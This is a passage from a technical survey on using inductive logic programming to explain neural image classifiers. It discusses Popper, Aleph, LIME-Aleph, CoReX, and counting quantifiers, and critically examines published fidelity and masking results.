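Because Aleph adds rules one by one, it can't guarantee that the final set is as small as possible. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, which searches over whole sets of rules instead. Popper generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into constraints on what it may generate next.

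In Cropper and Morel's example, the target is the last letter of a word. The positive examples pair "laura" with *a* and "penelope" with *e*. The negative examples pair "emma" with *m* and "james" with *e*. There are eight candidate hypotheses.

Popper first tries "the first letter", which covers neither positive example. Extra conditions can only make a rule cover less, so Popper also discards the two candidates that add conditions to it. Next it tries "the second letter", which happens to be correct for "laura" and "penelope" but wrongly gives *m* for "emma". Adding an alternative rule can't remove a wrong answer, so Popper discards this candidate and the two that add alternatives to it. The third attempt, "the first letter of the reversed word", passes, so three tests have settled seven of the eight candidates.

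Popper tries small hypotheses before large ones, so the first to pass is as small as possible. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) outlines the current version, which adds a "combine" stage. According to *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), Popper now saves any hypothesis that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then looks for the smallest combination that covers all the positives. Small rules are easier to read, but the smallest rule that fits a few of a classifier's answers may not be the one the classifier follows.

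### Language bias

Without restrictions, the number of possible rules is infinite. The restrictions that a user sets are known as the language bias. In Aleph these are mainly mode declarations, which list the predicates that may appear in a rule, how often each may appear, and what types of object they apply to. Popper needs only a list of permitted predicates, though the user can add types and other constraints. Some other systems use metarules, templates that fix a rule's shape. For example, the template

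```
P(x,y) ← Q(x,z) ∧ R(z,y)
```

gives the definition of "grandparent" when "parent" replaces both Q and R.

Cropper and Dumančić describe a trade-off in which too weak a bias makes the search take too long and too strong a bias excludes the correct rule from the candidates. The second problem is hard to notice when the aim is to explain a classifier. A system with a score that tolerates some errors can still return the best of the remaining rules, and the reader cannot tell from that rule that the classifier's true reason was excluded.

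A search limited to short rules can miss counts. Without a counting quantifier, the formula for "at least eight legs" has 44 conditions, and Yang and Song report that most earlier work limited the search to rules of length three. A user can supply "has eight legs" as a ready-made predicate, but then the user has already guessed the answer.

### What counts as noise

If a rule must be complete and consistent, one mislabelled example can exclude the correct rule. Aleph's score allows some errors. The first version of Popper did not, and could fail to return any rules from noisy data. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) presents a version that accepts imperfect hypotheses and uses the minimum description length principle, under which an extra rule must explain enough examples to justify its length. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a related principle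 and lets the user specify in advance how much noise to expect.

These methods assume that an example which doesn't fit the rule may have the wrong label. That assumption fails when the labels are a classifier's outputs. If a network rejects one particular tower for no apparent reason, the rejection is still part of the behavior the rule should explain, so a rule that ignores it has lower fidelity. Ignoring it may still be sensible, because a short rule with one exception is often more useful than a long rule with none, but the user should know that the rule is less faithful to the network in exchange for being shorter.

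The background knowledge can be wrong too. Cropper and Dumančić point out that most ILP systems assume it is perfect. If the software that describes the image labels a green patch blue, the learner cannot correct the error.

### LIME-Aleph step by step

Rabold and colleagues brought these pieces together in LIME-Aleph, which explains one decision of an image classifier. *HyDI* (2026) places the method in a line of work that began with visual attributes defined by hand, moved on to attributes extracted automatically, and later used concepts from a network's inner layers, as CoReX also does. LIME-Aleph is the second stage. It works as follows:

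1. Divide the image into a regular grid of square patches. Run LIME and keep the *k* patches with the largest positive coefficients.
2. Name each patch's colour by finding the nearest colour in a list. Compare the patches' centres to determine which relations hold. The options are left of, right of, top of and bottom of, plus "on" and "under" for direct neighbours.
3. Record the original image as the first positive example.
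4. For each relation between two patches, swap the two patches in the image and work out the relations again.
5. Run the classifier on the altered image. If the score for the class is at least θ, the image is a positive example, otherwise a negative one.
6. Give all the examples, with their colours and relations, to Aleph.

In the images that Rabold and colleagues used, every patch has a single colour, so step 1 can't use LIME's default of replacing a patch with its average colour, which would leave the patch unchanged.

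Step 4 is the main idea. Unlike LIME's deletions, a swap keeps both patches in the image and changes only where they are.

### The two block experiments

Rabold and colleagues generated 32 × 32 pixel images of coloured squares on a red background and trained a small convolutional network on each of two concepts. They left out the pooling layers that such networks often have, because pooling discards some information about location.

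The first concept was "a green square is left of a blue square". The network reached 93.47% accuracy on the validation images. It gave one image a score of 0.90. For that image, Rabold and colleagues kept three patches, expecting the two squares and one piece of background, and set θ to 0.8. This produced three positive and four negative examples. Aleph returned a single rule, that a green square is left of a blue one, which was correct for all seven examples. A second image led to a rule with a different form but the same meaning.

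The second concept was a tower of three squares, with blue at the bottom and cyan and green stacked directly on it in either order. The network's validation accuracy was 98.70%, and θ was again 0.8. With three patches, there were five positive and six negative examples. Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square is on top of another square, and it classified nine of the eleven examples correctly (81.82%). With four patches, the rule was that cyan is above blue. Rabold and colleagues call their tower explanations partial and "too general".

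The published numbers make it possible to work out what happened. A stack of three squares has ten relations. Each pair of neighbours has four ("top of", "bottom of", "on" and "under"), and the top and bottom squares have two ("top of" and "bottom of"). The algorithm makes one altered image for each relation, so it swaps each pair of neighbours four times and the top and bottom squares twice. Suppose the original tower is blue, cyan and green from the bottom up, and the network classifies every swap correctly. The table shows all six possible orders.

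| Order from the bottom | Tower? | Number of examples | "Cyan is on a square" | "Cyan is above blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, cyan, green | Yes | 1 (the original) | True | True |
| Blue, green, cyan | Yes | 4 | True | True |
| Cyan, blue, green | No | 4 | False | False |
| Green, cyan, blue | No | 2 | True | False |
| Green, blue, cyan | No | 0 | True | True |
| Cyan, green, blue | No | 0 | False | False |

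This gives five positive and six negative examples, and the first rule is wrong for two of the eleven. The examples include only four different pictures, and both errors are on the same picture.

The table also shows that "cyan is above blue" fits all four pictures, so a rule with a perfect score existed for three patches, though Aleph didn't find it. That rule would still have been wrong, because it accepts the order green, blue, cyan, which isn't a tower. No single swap turns the original into that order, so no example could have refuted the rule. Two swaps in a row would have been enough to produce a counterexample.

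### How much seven examples can show

The seven examples in the first experiment also include at most four different pictures, because three patches form only three pairs. This experiment looks more successful because the rule matches the concept that the images were designed to show.

If each pair contributes one relation and its inverse, exactly one of the three swaps left the label positive. Presumably that swap was between the background and either the green or the blue square, not between the two squares. The other coloured square then stayed where it was in every positive example and moved in every negative one. A classifier that checked only whether this square was in its original cell would have given the same seven labels. Aleph couldn't propose such a rule because colour was the only attribute that Rabold and colleagues allowed. It therefore learned a relation rather than a fixed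 position because of the language bias, not because of the examples.

Aleph's 100% is its fidelity on the same seven examples from which it learned the rule. The rule determined the correct labels, so it disagrees with the network exactly where the network makes a mistake. As a global explanation, its fidelity on the validation images would therefore be only 93.47%, the same as the network's accuracy. This is acceptable in a local explanation, but it means the network follows something slightly different from "green left of blue".

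The experiments are still useful as a proof of concept, which is how Rabold and colleagues describe them, and using artificial images means the intended rule is known. They show that the procedure can recover the right relation when its vocabulary contains it, but not how often it would return a plausible but wrong relation for a classifier whose rule nobody knows in advance. One way to find out would be to train networks on concepts outside the vocabulary, such as "green is in the third column", and see what Aleph returns.

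### What a swap can reveal

Swapping two patches leaves the same patches in the image, so a classifier that responds only to which patches are present must give the same output. If the output changes, the classifier depends on position or arrangement. This inference doesn't need Aleph, and it is the strongest evidence the method provides.

Swapping the top and bottom squares of a tower reverses the order of all three pairs, so a changed output doesn't identify which relation is responsible. An unchanged output doesn't show that arrangement is irrelevant, either. The network should accept the tower after cyan and green trade places, but it would reject most other rearrangements.

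Swapping whole parts of an image can't show that a classifier relies on a count, because the count stays the same. If the program swaps two whole legs of an eight-legged spider, the spider still has eight legs. "Has eight legs" is then true of every example, so adding it to a rule can't exclude any negative examples or improve the score. If the classifier only counts legs, there won't be any negative examples, and the rule with no conditions, "everything is a spider", gets the best possible score. Rules with "all" have the same problem, because if every seat on a bus is occupied, that is still true after two seats are swapped.

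In step 1, LIME makes copies of the image with fewer legs, but LIME-Aleph keeps only the coefficients from that step and doesn't pass the copies to Aleph. Adding them as examples would be a simple extension. With a predicate for "different from", a rule could then in principle require several distinct legs, though deletions alone still couldn't separate "exactly eight" from "at least eight".

A square on a plain background can move without leaving a trace, but parts of a photograph are harder to exchange. If a program swaps a teapot's spout and handle, the result has torn edges and two parts that no longer join the pot. The classifier's score may then fall because of the damage rather than the new arrangement. A bad cut through a leg could also change the number of legs that a classifier detects. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that irregular regions are hard to exchange, and suggest placing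 a standard shape, such as a circle, around important regions so that they fit each other's places. They also knew in advance how many squares mattered, so they knew how many patches to keep. For other images, they recommend keeping too many patches rather than too few.

Methods outside image classification also rely on a vocabulary chosen beforehand. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from the behaviour of trained agents, using predicates that the user defines. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) uses LIME to select the relevant columns of a table, and an ILP algorithm then learns general rules with exceptions, like "birds fly unless they are penguins". The variable in these rules stands for a whole row, such as one patient,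 so they too are first-order in form but don't describe relations between parts.

### Near misses as explanations

A swapped image that the classifier only just rejects is a near miss in Winston's sense, and it can help a person as well as a learning program. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid's GenME method finds near misses for rules learned with ILP. It takes a rule that covers the example and replaces a predicate with its opposite, such as "apart" with "touching". It then searches the existing examples for one that satisfies the altered rule but doesn't belong to the concept. The miss is nearer when GenME has to exchange fewer objects in the rule.

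For the first arch, the nearest miss is the structure with touching bricks. To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, GenME changes "male" to "female" and finds Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid asked 73 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The near miss scored higher for understanding what "grandfather" excludes (4.30, against 2.95 for the general rule), while the rule scored higher for understanding the concept in general (4.97, against 2.93 for the near miss).

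GenME checks its near misses against the learned rule and never queries a neural network. If the rule is an unfaithful surrogate for the network, the network might accept an example that the explanation presents as a miss. The "cyan is above blue" rule would cause the opposite error. The tower with green at the bottom is a near miss for the concept, but GenME could never offer it as one because it satisfies the rule.

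## Finding the parts and relations that a rule refers to

LIME-Aleph could describe its block images in a few words because each patch had exactly one colour. A photograph of a spider is a grid of pixels, with no labels for the legs and no borders between them. Before an ILP system can learn "at least eight legs", a program or a person has to turn the pixels into a structure with eight objects, *l1* to *l8*, where Leg is true of each. Linking predicates to an image, or to a classifier's activations, is called grounding.

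To check a rule such as "at least eight legs", a program has to find each leg separately. A single score for the whole image doesn't give the number of legs, since a score of 0.9 is compatible with one leg or with eight. If the detector gives a score for every location instead, the program can join neighbouring high scores into regions and treat each region as an object. This miscounts two crossed legs as one object and a leg behind a twig as two. The program also has to assign each leg to an animal. Otherwise a picture of two beetles, with twelve legs between them, would satisfy the rule.

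The objects and predicates in a rule can come from a separate detector or from the classifier's own activations. A separate detector provides distinct, named objects, but the classifier may not represent anything like them. Activations are part of the classifier, but the network's units are unlabeled, so someone has to find out what they respond to.

### Objects from a separate detector

In *Augmenting Neural Nets with Symbolic Synthesis*, Murali and Madhusudan (2019) built first-order structures from the output of YOLO, a neural network that draws labelled boxes around objects. Each box becomes an object in the domain. A program compares the boxes' coordinates to work out relations such as left of, above and within. A count relation records how many boxes have each label, as in count(cow, 5).

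The structures served to solve picture puzzles. In each puzzle, a few example images have something in common, and a solver searches for a formula that is true of all of them and of exactly one candidate image. For 342 of 380 puzzles, Murali and Madhusudan judged that the formula made sense. It often differed from the one they had in mind. For "a bus with people in it", the solver found "a person whose box is within another box", which is also true of a pedestrian in front of the bus. For two cats on one couch, the most common formula was

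```
∃x ∀y ∃z ( Within(z,x) ∧ x≠y )
```

Different variables have to stand for different objects here, since otherwise *y* could be *x* and the formula would never be true. With this restriction, the formula means that at least two things are on *x*. It doesn't refer to cats or couches, or use the count relation, which appears in none of the most common formulas.

Most failures came from the grounding, either because YOLO had not recognised the objects correctly or because a relation between two-dimensional bounding boxes did not hold in the real scene. Because detectors miss objects, Murali and Madhusudan also steered the solver away from formulas that depend on an object being absent.

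To explain a classifier this way, one would replace the puzzle images with images the classifier accepts and rejects. Suppose a classifier recognises full buses by the amount of dark texture behind the windows. With a detector for seats and passengers, the solver could find the rule "all seats are occupied", which could have high fidelity even though the classifier represents neither seats nor passengers. Labels from people have the same limitation. Rabold (2023), in *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming*, built an annotation system in which people name image patches and the relations between them. This gives Aleph predicates that a reader can understand, but the system does not link them to the network's activations.

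### Part detectors trained on a network's activations

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, looked for named parts inside the network. Their Picasso dataset consists of face collages. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth are either in their natural places or mixed up, so a network can't separate the classes by checking which parts are present. Three networks learned the task with over 99% accuracy. The method then has four steps:

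1. For each kind of part, train a linear classifier on about 450 images with the part's outline marked. It predicts from the activations at each location whether the part is there. Average several such classifiers to make the result more stable.
2. Keep the largest region that the classifier finds, or the two largest for eyes, and record its midpoint.
3. Compare the midpoints to determine which parts are left of or above which others.
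4. Give Aleph 100 images, namely the 50 from each predicted class whose scores are closest to 0.5.

For the network VGG16, the result in our notation was

```
Face(x) ← PartOf(a,x) ∧ Nose(a) ∧ PartOf(b,x) ∧ Mouth(b)
          ∧ PartOf(c,x) ∧ TopOf(a,b) ∧ TopOf(c,a)
```

The rule requires the nose to be above the mouth and something else to be above the nose. If the mixing only exchanges parts among the four positions, there are 12 possible arrangements, and only the correct face satisfies the rule. The rule agreed with VGG16 on 99.60% of 1,998 images, and the rules for AlexNet and ResNeXt-50 reached 99.05% and 99.75%. Aleph had learned from only 100 of these images, so this agreement is much better evidence than LIME-Aleph's perfect score on seven examples.

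The variables in this rule stand for parts, but the method fixes the number of parts in advance. A version for spiders that kept the eight largest leg regions would also select eight legs on a centipede, so it could never learn that a class depends on having eight legs.

Training a detector for a part on the network's activations doesn't guarantee that the network uses the part, either. For AlexNet, the best layer for detecting noses was an early one that the training on faces had left unchanged, so the information about noses was there before the network learned anything about the task. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid acknowledge that their chosen concepts may not match the features that determine the decision.

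Marking outlines is laborious, so Ferreira dos Santos tried to automate the naming in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (2025). The language model GPT-4 listed phrases for each class, and a program used a model trained on images and text to match them to neurons. The ten most active neurons for each image became facts for an ILP system. With 4,000 training images, the rules reached an accuracy of only 0.206 on a dataset with ten classes and 0.093 on one with forty. A linear classifier trained after the concept-extraction step reached 0.675 and 0.718, which suggests that the activations held far more information than the rules captured.

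The labels partly explain the failure. "Shaped object" appeared in almost every class, and "watching TV" appeared with "fresh vegetables" and "clean dishes". A relation such as "arm part of a person" was also a single label for a neuron, with no separate objects for the arm and the person.

### CoReX step by step

CoReX, the system that Finzel and colleagues used for the teapots, starts with the network's filters and names the concepts last. A filter is a small pattern detector that a convolutional network applies at every position in the image. CoReX treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept, which gives 512 concepts for VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

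**1. Pass the class score backwards.** This is layer-wise relevance propagation. A neuron *i* receives relevance from each neuron *j* in the layer above according to its share of *j*'s input:

```
Ri = sum over j of ( ai·wij / sum over all inputs k of ak·wkj ) · Rj
```

where *ai* is the activation of neuron *i* and *wij* is the weight of its connection to *j*. If *j* has relevance 0.9 and two inputs that contribute 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3.

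**2. CoReX does this for one filter at a time.** It sets the relevance of all other filters to zero before continuing to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows where the filter counted for or against the chosen class. This step is called concept relevance propagation.

The third step adds a filter to the background knowledge only if its relevance for the image reaches a threshold. This threshold is a quantile of the relevance values in the dataset, so it adapts to each network.

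**4. Draw polygons** around the relevant pixels of each remaining filter.

**5. Compute spatial relations between the polygons.** "Right of" compares the horizontal positions of their centres. Other relations cover compass directions, overlap, containment and distance.

**6. Run Aleph**, with the network's own decisions as labels.

The teapot rule then looks like this in the programming language Prolog:

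```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

"Pos" means that the filter counted in favour of the class. Aleph outputs rules of the form "teapot, if concept 30 is right of concept 9". People supply the words "spout" and "handle" after inspecting the image regions where each filter matters most.

The only variable in the rule is *A*, the image. Spout and handle are fixed names for filters, so each condition is a yes-or-no feature of the whole image, as in VisionLogic. With 512 filters, each relation adds 261,632 features, one for each ordered pair of filters. CoReX can search these features automatically, which is an advance over writing them by hand. But its rules have no variable for a leg, so they can't require eight different legs that activate the same filter.

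### Fidelity and masking results

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on Picasso faces, portraits labelled female or male, teapots and vases, and slides of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. They used ResNet-50 for the tissue and VGG16 for everything else.

They also tested whether the network depends on the filters in the rules. They first masked the irrelevant filters, setting to zero every filter that was not in the background knowledge. Then they masked the filters in the rules as well. The last two columns give the network's F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every member of the target class and raises no false alarms.

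| Images | Filters in the rules | Fidelity | F1 with irrelevant filters masked | F1 with rule filters masked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, training | 44 | 0.986 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Faces, test | 31 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women, training | 10 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Women, test | 10 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots, training | 10 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tissue, training | 6 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
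| Tissue, test | 7 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Fidelity ranges from 0.986 to 1.0, but Aleph learned a new set of rules for each row, so fidelity was measured on the same images that the rules were learned from. This applies even to the "test" images, which are images that the network had not trained on. On the training faces, the most general rule covers only 44 of the 257 images that the network accepted, whereas with named parts a single rule covered almost all of them.

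Fidelity also doesn't settle which filters matter. Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper, using two different restrictions on the search. On the training portraits of women, both versions agreed with the network on 99.75% of images, but one set of rules contained two filters and the other 286. (Popper did worse on the faces, with fidelity between 0.846 and 0.890.)

A relational rule may also separate the classes only because its two filters are relevant in one class and not in the other, since CoReX records a relation only if both filters have passed the threshold. In a picture of a vase, the spout filter may have little relevance or count against "teapot", so the fact "spout right of handle" is missing however the parts are arranged. The rules for men in the test portraits seem to work this way. One requires filter 259 to be above filter 417 and covers 144 images, while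 another requires filter 259 to be below filter 417 and covers 25. Unless the two rules differ in whether the filters count for or against the class, together they require little more than that both filters are relevant. Running Aleph without any relations and comparing the fidelity would show how much the relations add.

Masking gives more direct evidence about the filters. When the 44 filters are masked, the network's F1 score on the training faces collapses, so the network clearly depends on some of them. It is less clear whether it depends on them more than on other relevant filters, because the experiment does not mask 44 of those for comparison.

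For teapots, the network classifies its training images just as well without any of the ten filters in the rules, including the ones for "spout" and "handle". Other filters may respond to the same parts, in which case the explanation could still name the right parts, or the network may recognise teapots by something other than these parts. The rules' fidelity of 0.997 does not show which is the case.

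Masking, like deleting parts of a picture, removes concepts but not relations, so even a large drop in F1 does not show whether the relation matters.

The Picasso faces dataset partly makes up for this because both classes contain the same parts, so a network with an F1 score of 0.99 must be using their positions. But the collages put the parts in roughly the same places each time, so a rule like "the mouth is in the lower middle of the picture" works about as well as "the nose is above the mouth". Moving the whole face within the picture would separate these two explanations, since it changes every part's position but none of the relations between parts. Teapots and vases help less because they differ in their parts as well as in how the parts are arranged. Finzel and colleagues call for more datasets in which the class depends on relations between concepts and not just on their presence.

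### Classifiers that start from objects

One can build a classifier that has to use objects, instead of searching a trained network for them. *Right for the Right Concept*, by Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, does this with two modules. The first splits a scene into objects and produces a table of their predicted shapes, sizes, colours and materials. The second receives only this table, with the objects in no particular order, and chooses the class. An attribution method then scores the entries of the table, so an explanation can refer to the colour of a single cube.

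Stammer and colleagues tested the classifier on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes with misleading patterns in the training images. Scenes in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but it can be any colour in the test images. Class 2 has a similar misleading pattern in the material of a sphere. A heatmap can't reveal that a classifier relies on the cube's colour instead of its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

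| Classifier | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.55% | 70.34% |
| The same, with corrected heatmaps | 99.69% | 70.77% |
| Object-based classifier | 98.55% | 81.71% |
| The same, with corrected table entries | 100.00% | 91.31% |

The corrections were applied by adding a training penalty for explanations that differed from the right ones. Correcting the attributes helped a lot, but training the ordinary network to highlight the right objects barely helped. In another run, Stammer and colleagues applied only one rule to the object-based classifier, that it should never use the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.59%, though the average over all classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. This is good evidence that the classifier had relied on the colour, since discouraging its use changed the decisions.

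The grounding is reliable here because the first module had already learned from scenes with labelled objects. Most of the remaining errors still come from the grounding, since the second module reached near-perfect test accuracy when it received the true attributes. This approach can't explain an existing photo classifier, because an ordinary one contains no table of object attributes.

In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) try to learn rules without object labels. Their system, γILP, learns from Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of coloured shapes on a grey background. It cuts out every area that isn't grey, groups similar cut-outs into clusters, and learns rules with placeholder predicates such as *p1*, a form of predicate invention. Multimodal language models then suggest names for the placeholders based on the cut-outs.

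With 30 training and 30 test images per pattern, the best of ten runs reached an accuracy of 1.00 for "at least one red object" and "at least one triangle". It reached 0.75 for a harder pattern with two pairs of shapes. In one pair the shapes have the same colour, and in the other they have different colours. One of the rules for this pattern was

```
Positive ← p1(V,R)
```

*V* and *R* each stand for a cluster, and γILP treats p1(V,R) as true whenever the picture contains a member of each, so at this stage the rule means only that two kinds of object occur together. The language models described the clusters as the same shape in different colours, and Gao and colleagues generalised this to any two objects. The relation therefore comes from naming the clusters, not from comparing pairs of objects during learning. The final rule is true of every positive picture, but it is also true of some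 negative ones because it leaves out the other pair.

Two red triangles belong to the same cluster, so these rules can't count them. Cutting out everything that isn't grey works for separate shapes on a plain background, but it wouldn't separate a spider's legs from its body. Gao and colleagues leave spatial relations to future work, and their method learns from the correct class labels, not a classifier's predictions.

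### Teapots that face the other way

Even when a grounding finds every part correctly, it can produce a relation that fails for much of the class. For example, "the spout is right of the handle" is false for teapots that face left. CoReX's most general left-right rule for teapots covers 89 of the 161 images that the network classified as teapots, so the others need different rules.

Adding "or the spout is left of the handle" covers both directions, but the combined condition is true of almost any two parts that aren't exactly above one another, so in effect it requires only a spout and a handle. The relation "the body is between the spout and the handle" works better because it stays true in the mirror image and still excludes a pot with both parts on the same side. CoReX has no such relation among three different parts. Its closest relation is "surrounded by", which requires regions of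 the same filter on both sides.

"Left", "right" and "above" depend on a frame of reference. In a portrait, the person's left eye is usually on the right side of the picture. CoReX uses the picture's frame, so "above" means closer to the top edge, and turning a photograph of a teapot upside down puts the lid below the pot. In the teapot's own frame, the lid stays on top. To use that frame, a program first has to work out which way up the teapot is, for example by finding its base, which is another part the program can miss.

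The correct frame depends on the classifier. If a network gives a photograph and its mirror image the same score, its decision can't depend on the spout being on the right. Training often encourages networks to score the two images alike. Finzel and colleagues, for example, added horizontally flipped images to the training data for the bird classifiers in their study with experts. A left-right rule would therefore be a doubtful explanation of those networks, even if it fitted every picture in a sample.

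### Legs that touch, hide or go missing

Suppose two of a spider's eight legs cross. A program that treats each connected region as a leg counts seven. If another leg passes behind a twig, the program may count its two visible pieces separately and get eight. The total is then correct, but three of the regions aren't single, whole legs. Checking only the total would miss this error, and a rule about the length or position of a leg would use the wrong objects.

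If a leaf covers two of a spider's legs, the picture shows only six. A person who says "it has eight legs" may be inferring the other two from knowing that it is a spider, but then the count can't be the reason for the classification. An explanation of an image classifier has to refer to what the picture contains, so Leg should mean "visible leg". "Exactly eight legs" is then false of this picture, and a network that still outputs "spider" must be using a looser rule or something else.

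The more parts a rule requires, the more often missed detections will make it fail. If a detector finds each visible leg 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66% of the time. At the same rate, it would find both a spout and a handle about 90% of the time. To find all eight legs 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.4% per leg. Missed detections can also make a rule with "all" hold when it should fail. For example, if the detector misses the only empty seat, "all seats are occupied" will be evaluated as true.

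CoReX disagreed with the network on only one of the 331 teapot and vase images. The network correctly classified a teapot, but the spout filter was not among the most relevant filters, so the spout never entered the background knowledge. Under negation as failure, the missing fact counted as false, and so the teapot rule failed. Finzel and colleagues treat such cases as useful signs of an unusual image. That may be right, but a missing fact in CoReX can mean that the picture has no visible spout, that the filter didn't detect it, or that the network detected it and gave it little weight. The missing fact reveals something about how the network made its decision only in the last case. Lowering the threshold for this image would help distinguish the cases, because a spout that the filter had detected should then appear with a small relevance score.

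## Explanations that count

Even when a program finds every leg in a picture, "it has eight legs" can mean two things. Someone who needs eight chairs and owns ten can truthfully say that they have eight chairs, so the sentence might mean "at least eight". A biologist who says that spiders have eight legs means exactly eight. With the counting quantifier ∃≥k, and L(y) as shorthand for Leg(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x), the definitions are

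```
at least k:   ∃≥k y L(y)
at most k:    ¬ ∃≥(k+1) y L(y)
exactly k:    ∃≥k y L(y)  ∧  ¬ ∃≥(k+1) y L(y)
```

The plain first-order formula for "at least eight" has 28 inequalities, one for each pair of variables. "Exactly eight" also has to deny "at least nine", which takes nine more variables and 36 more inequalities:

```
  ∃y1 … ∃y8 ( L(y1) ∧ … ∧ L(y8) ∧ y1≠y2 ∧ … ∧ y7≠y8 )
∧ ¬ ∃y1 … ∃y9 ( L(y1) ∧ … ∧ L(y9) ∧ y1≠y2 ∧ … ∧ y8≠y9 )
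```

This takes 64 inequalities, and "exactly k" takes k² in general. A shorter version replaces the second line with the statement that every leg is one of the eight already named, which uses eight equations instead of 36 inequalities.

Grohe (2021) points out in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* that the counting quantifier adds nothing to what first-order logic can express, because this expansion is always possible. It does make formulas shorter. In Grohe's example, "every node of a graph has at least d neighbours" takes two variables with a counting quantifier, but every equivalent formula without one needs at least d + 1, so the extra length is unavoidable. A learner that tries short rules first can therefore find "at least eight legs" easily if the count is a single condition.

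### "Most" and "an even number"

A counting quantifier contains a fixed number, but many everyday explanations don't. "The bus is busy because more seats are occupied than empty" compares two numbers, neither of which we know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) covers such cases by treating a quantifier as a condition on two sets. If A is the set of seats and B the set of occupied things, the conditions are

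```
all:               |A − B| = 0
at least five:     |A ∩ B| ≥ 5
most:              |A ∩ B| > |A − B|
an even number:    |A ∩ B| is even
```

where |…| is the size of a set. First-order logic can define the first two but not the last two, even if every domain is finite.

To see why, take any formula with at most ten nested quantifiers, which can refer to at most ten seats at a time. Compare a bus with ten occupied and ten empty seats to one with eleven occupied and ten empty. Whichever ten seats someone picks on one bus, there are matching seats on the other, so the formula is true of both buses or of neither. But most seats are occupied only on the second bus, and the number of occupied seats is even only on the first. A formula with more quantifiers fails in the same way on larger buses. (Relations between seats, such as left-of, make the proof harder but don't change the result.)

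Adding a quantifier for "most things" isn't enough to express "most seats are occupied", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on ordinary quantifiers. The child's drawing from the first section has 16 objects, of which three are seats. "Most things are occupied seats" is false there even though all three seats are occupied. "Most things are occupied if they are seats" would be true even if all three were empty, because the other 13 objects aren't seats. "Most" therefore needs its domain, here the seats, as a separate argument.

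As with numbered seats, setting a maximum size removes the difficulty in principle. For buses with up to 100 seats, "more occupied than empty" is equivalent to 50 cases joined by "or": no empty seats and at least one occupied, exactly one empty and at least two occupied, and so on. The formula is correct, but a reader would have to work out that it expresses a comparison.

Being outside first-order logic doesn't make a quantifier difficult to check. Imagine a simple machine that looks at the seats one by one. For "at least eight occupied" it needs nine states, one for each count from zero to eight, and it stays in the last one. For "an even number" it needs only two states and switches between them at each passenger. Johan van Benthem proved in 1986 that the first-order quantifiers are exactly those that such a machine can check, in any order, without ever returning to a state it has left.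 "Even" fails this condition despite needing fewer states than "at least eight". "Most" does need more, namely a memory that can grow with the bus. "Even" is also out of reach for one common type of neural network that operates on graphs, according to a proof by Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*

### Counting terms

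First-order logic with counting, which Kuske and Schweikardt introduced in 2017, can express all of these sentences directly. Van Bergerem (2019), in *Learning Concepts Definable in First-Order Logic with Counting*, compares it to the database language SQL, which has a COUNT operator that plain first-order logic lacks. The logic adds counting terms. The term #(y).φ(y) stands for the number of objects *y* that make φ true, and formulas can compare such numbers, add them or multiply them:

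```
eight legs:    #(y).( Leg(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ) = 8

busy bus:      #(y).( Seat(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ∧ Occupied(y) )
             > #(y).( Seat(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ∧ ¬Occupied(y) )
```

A counting term can also be a classifier by itself, with whole numbers as its classes. *Learning Aggregate Queries Defined by First-Order Logic with Counting* (2024) gives the example of an office where a colleague's popularity equals the number of cakes they have brought in, with chocolate cakes counting twice.

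An aggregate is a function that turns a set of objects into a single value, such as a count, sum, average or maximum. *Learning Concepts Described by Weight Aggregation Logic* (van Bergerem and Schweikardt, 2020) extends the logic to sums of numerical weights, so that a formula can pick out customers who account for more than 1% of a shop's sales. For images, the weights could be areas. The explanation "overcast because clouds cover more than half of the sky" depends on the sum of the clouds' areas, not on the number of clouds.

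### What is provable about learning counts

Theorists have studied how to learn such formulas from labelled examples. The examples are objects in one large structure, such as a database, and the task is to find a formula that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. A collection of pictures fits this description if we treat it as a single structure in which no relation connects objects from different pictures.

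On arbitrary structures, the problem is hard even without counting. *The Parameterized Complexity of Learning Monadic Second-Order Logic* (2023) cites a proof that learning first-order formulas is "AW[\*]-hard". In practice, this means the running time, unless a standard conjecture is false, grows as a power of the structure's size, with an exponent that increases with the formula's complexity.

Most of the positive results limit the degree, the number of other objects to which any one object is directly related. Van Bergerem proves that if the degree is small and a counting formula of limited complexity fits the examples, an algorithm can find a fitting formula without reading the whole structure. A small degree is a mild condition for pictures, because with at most 50 objects in each picture, no object has a degree above 49, even if left-of relates every pair.

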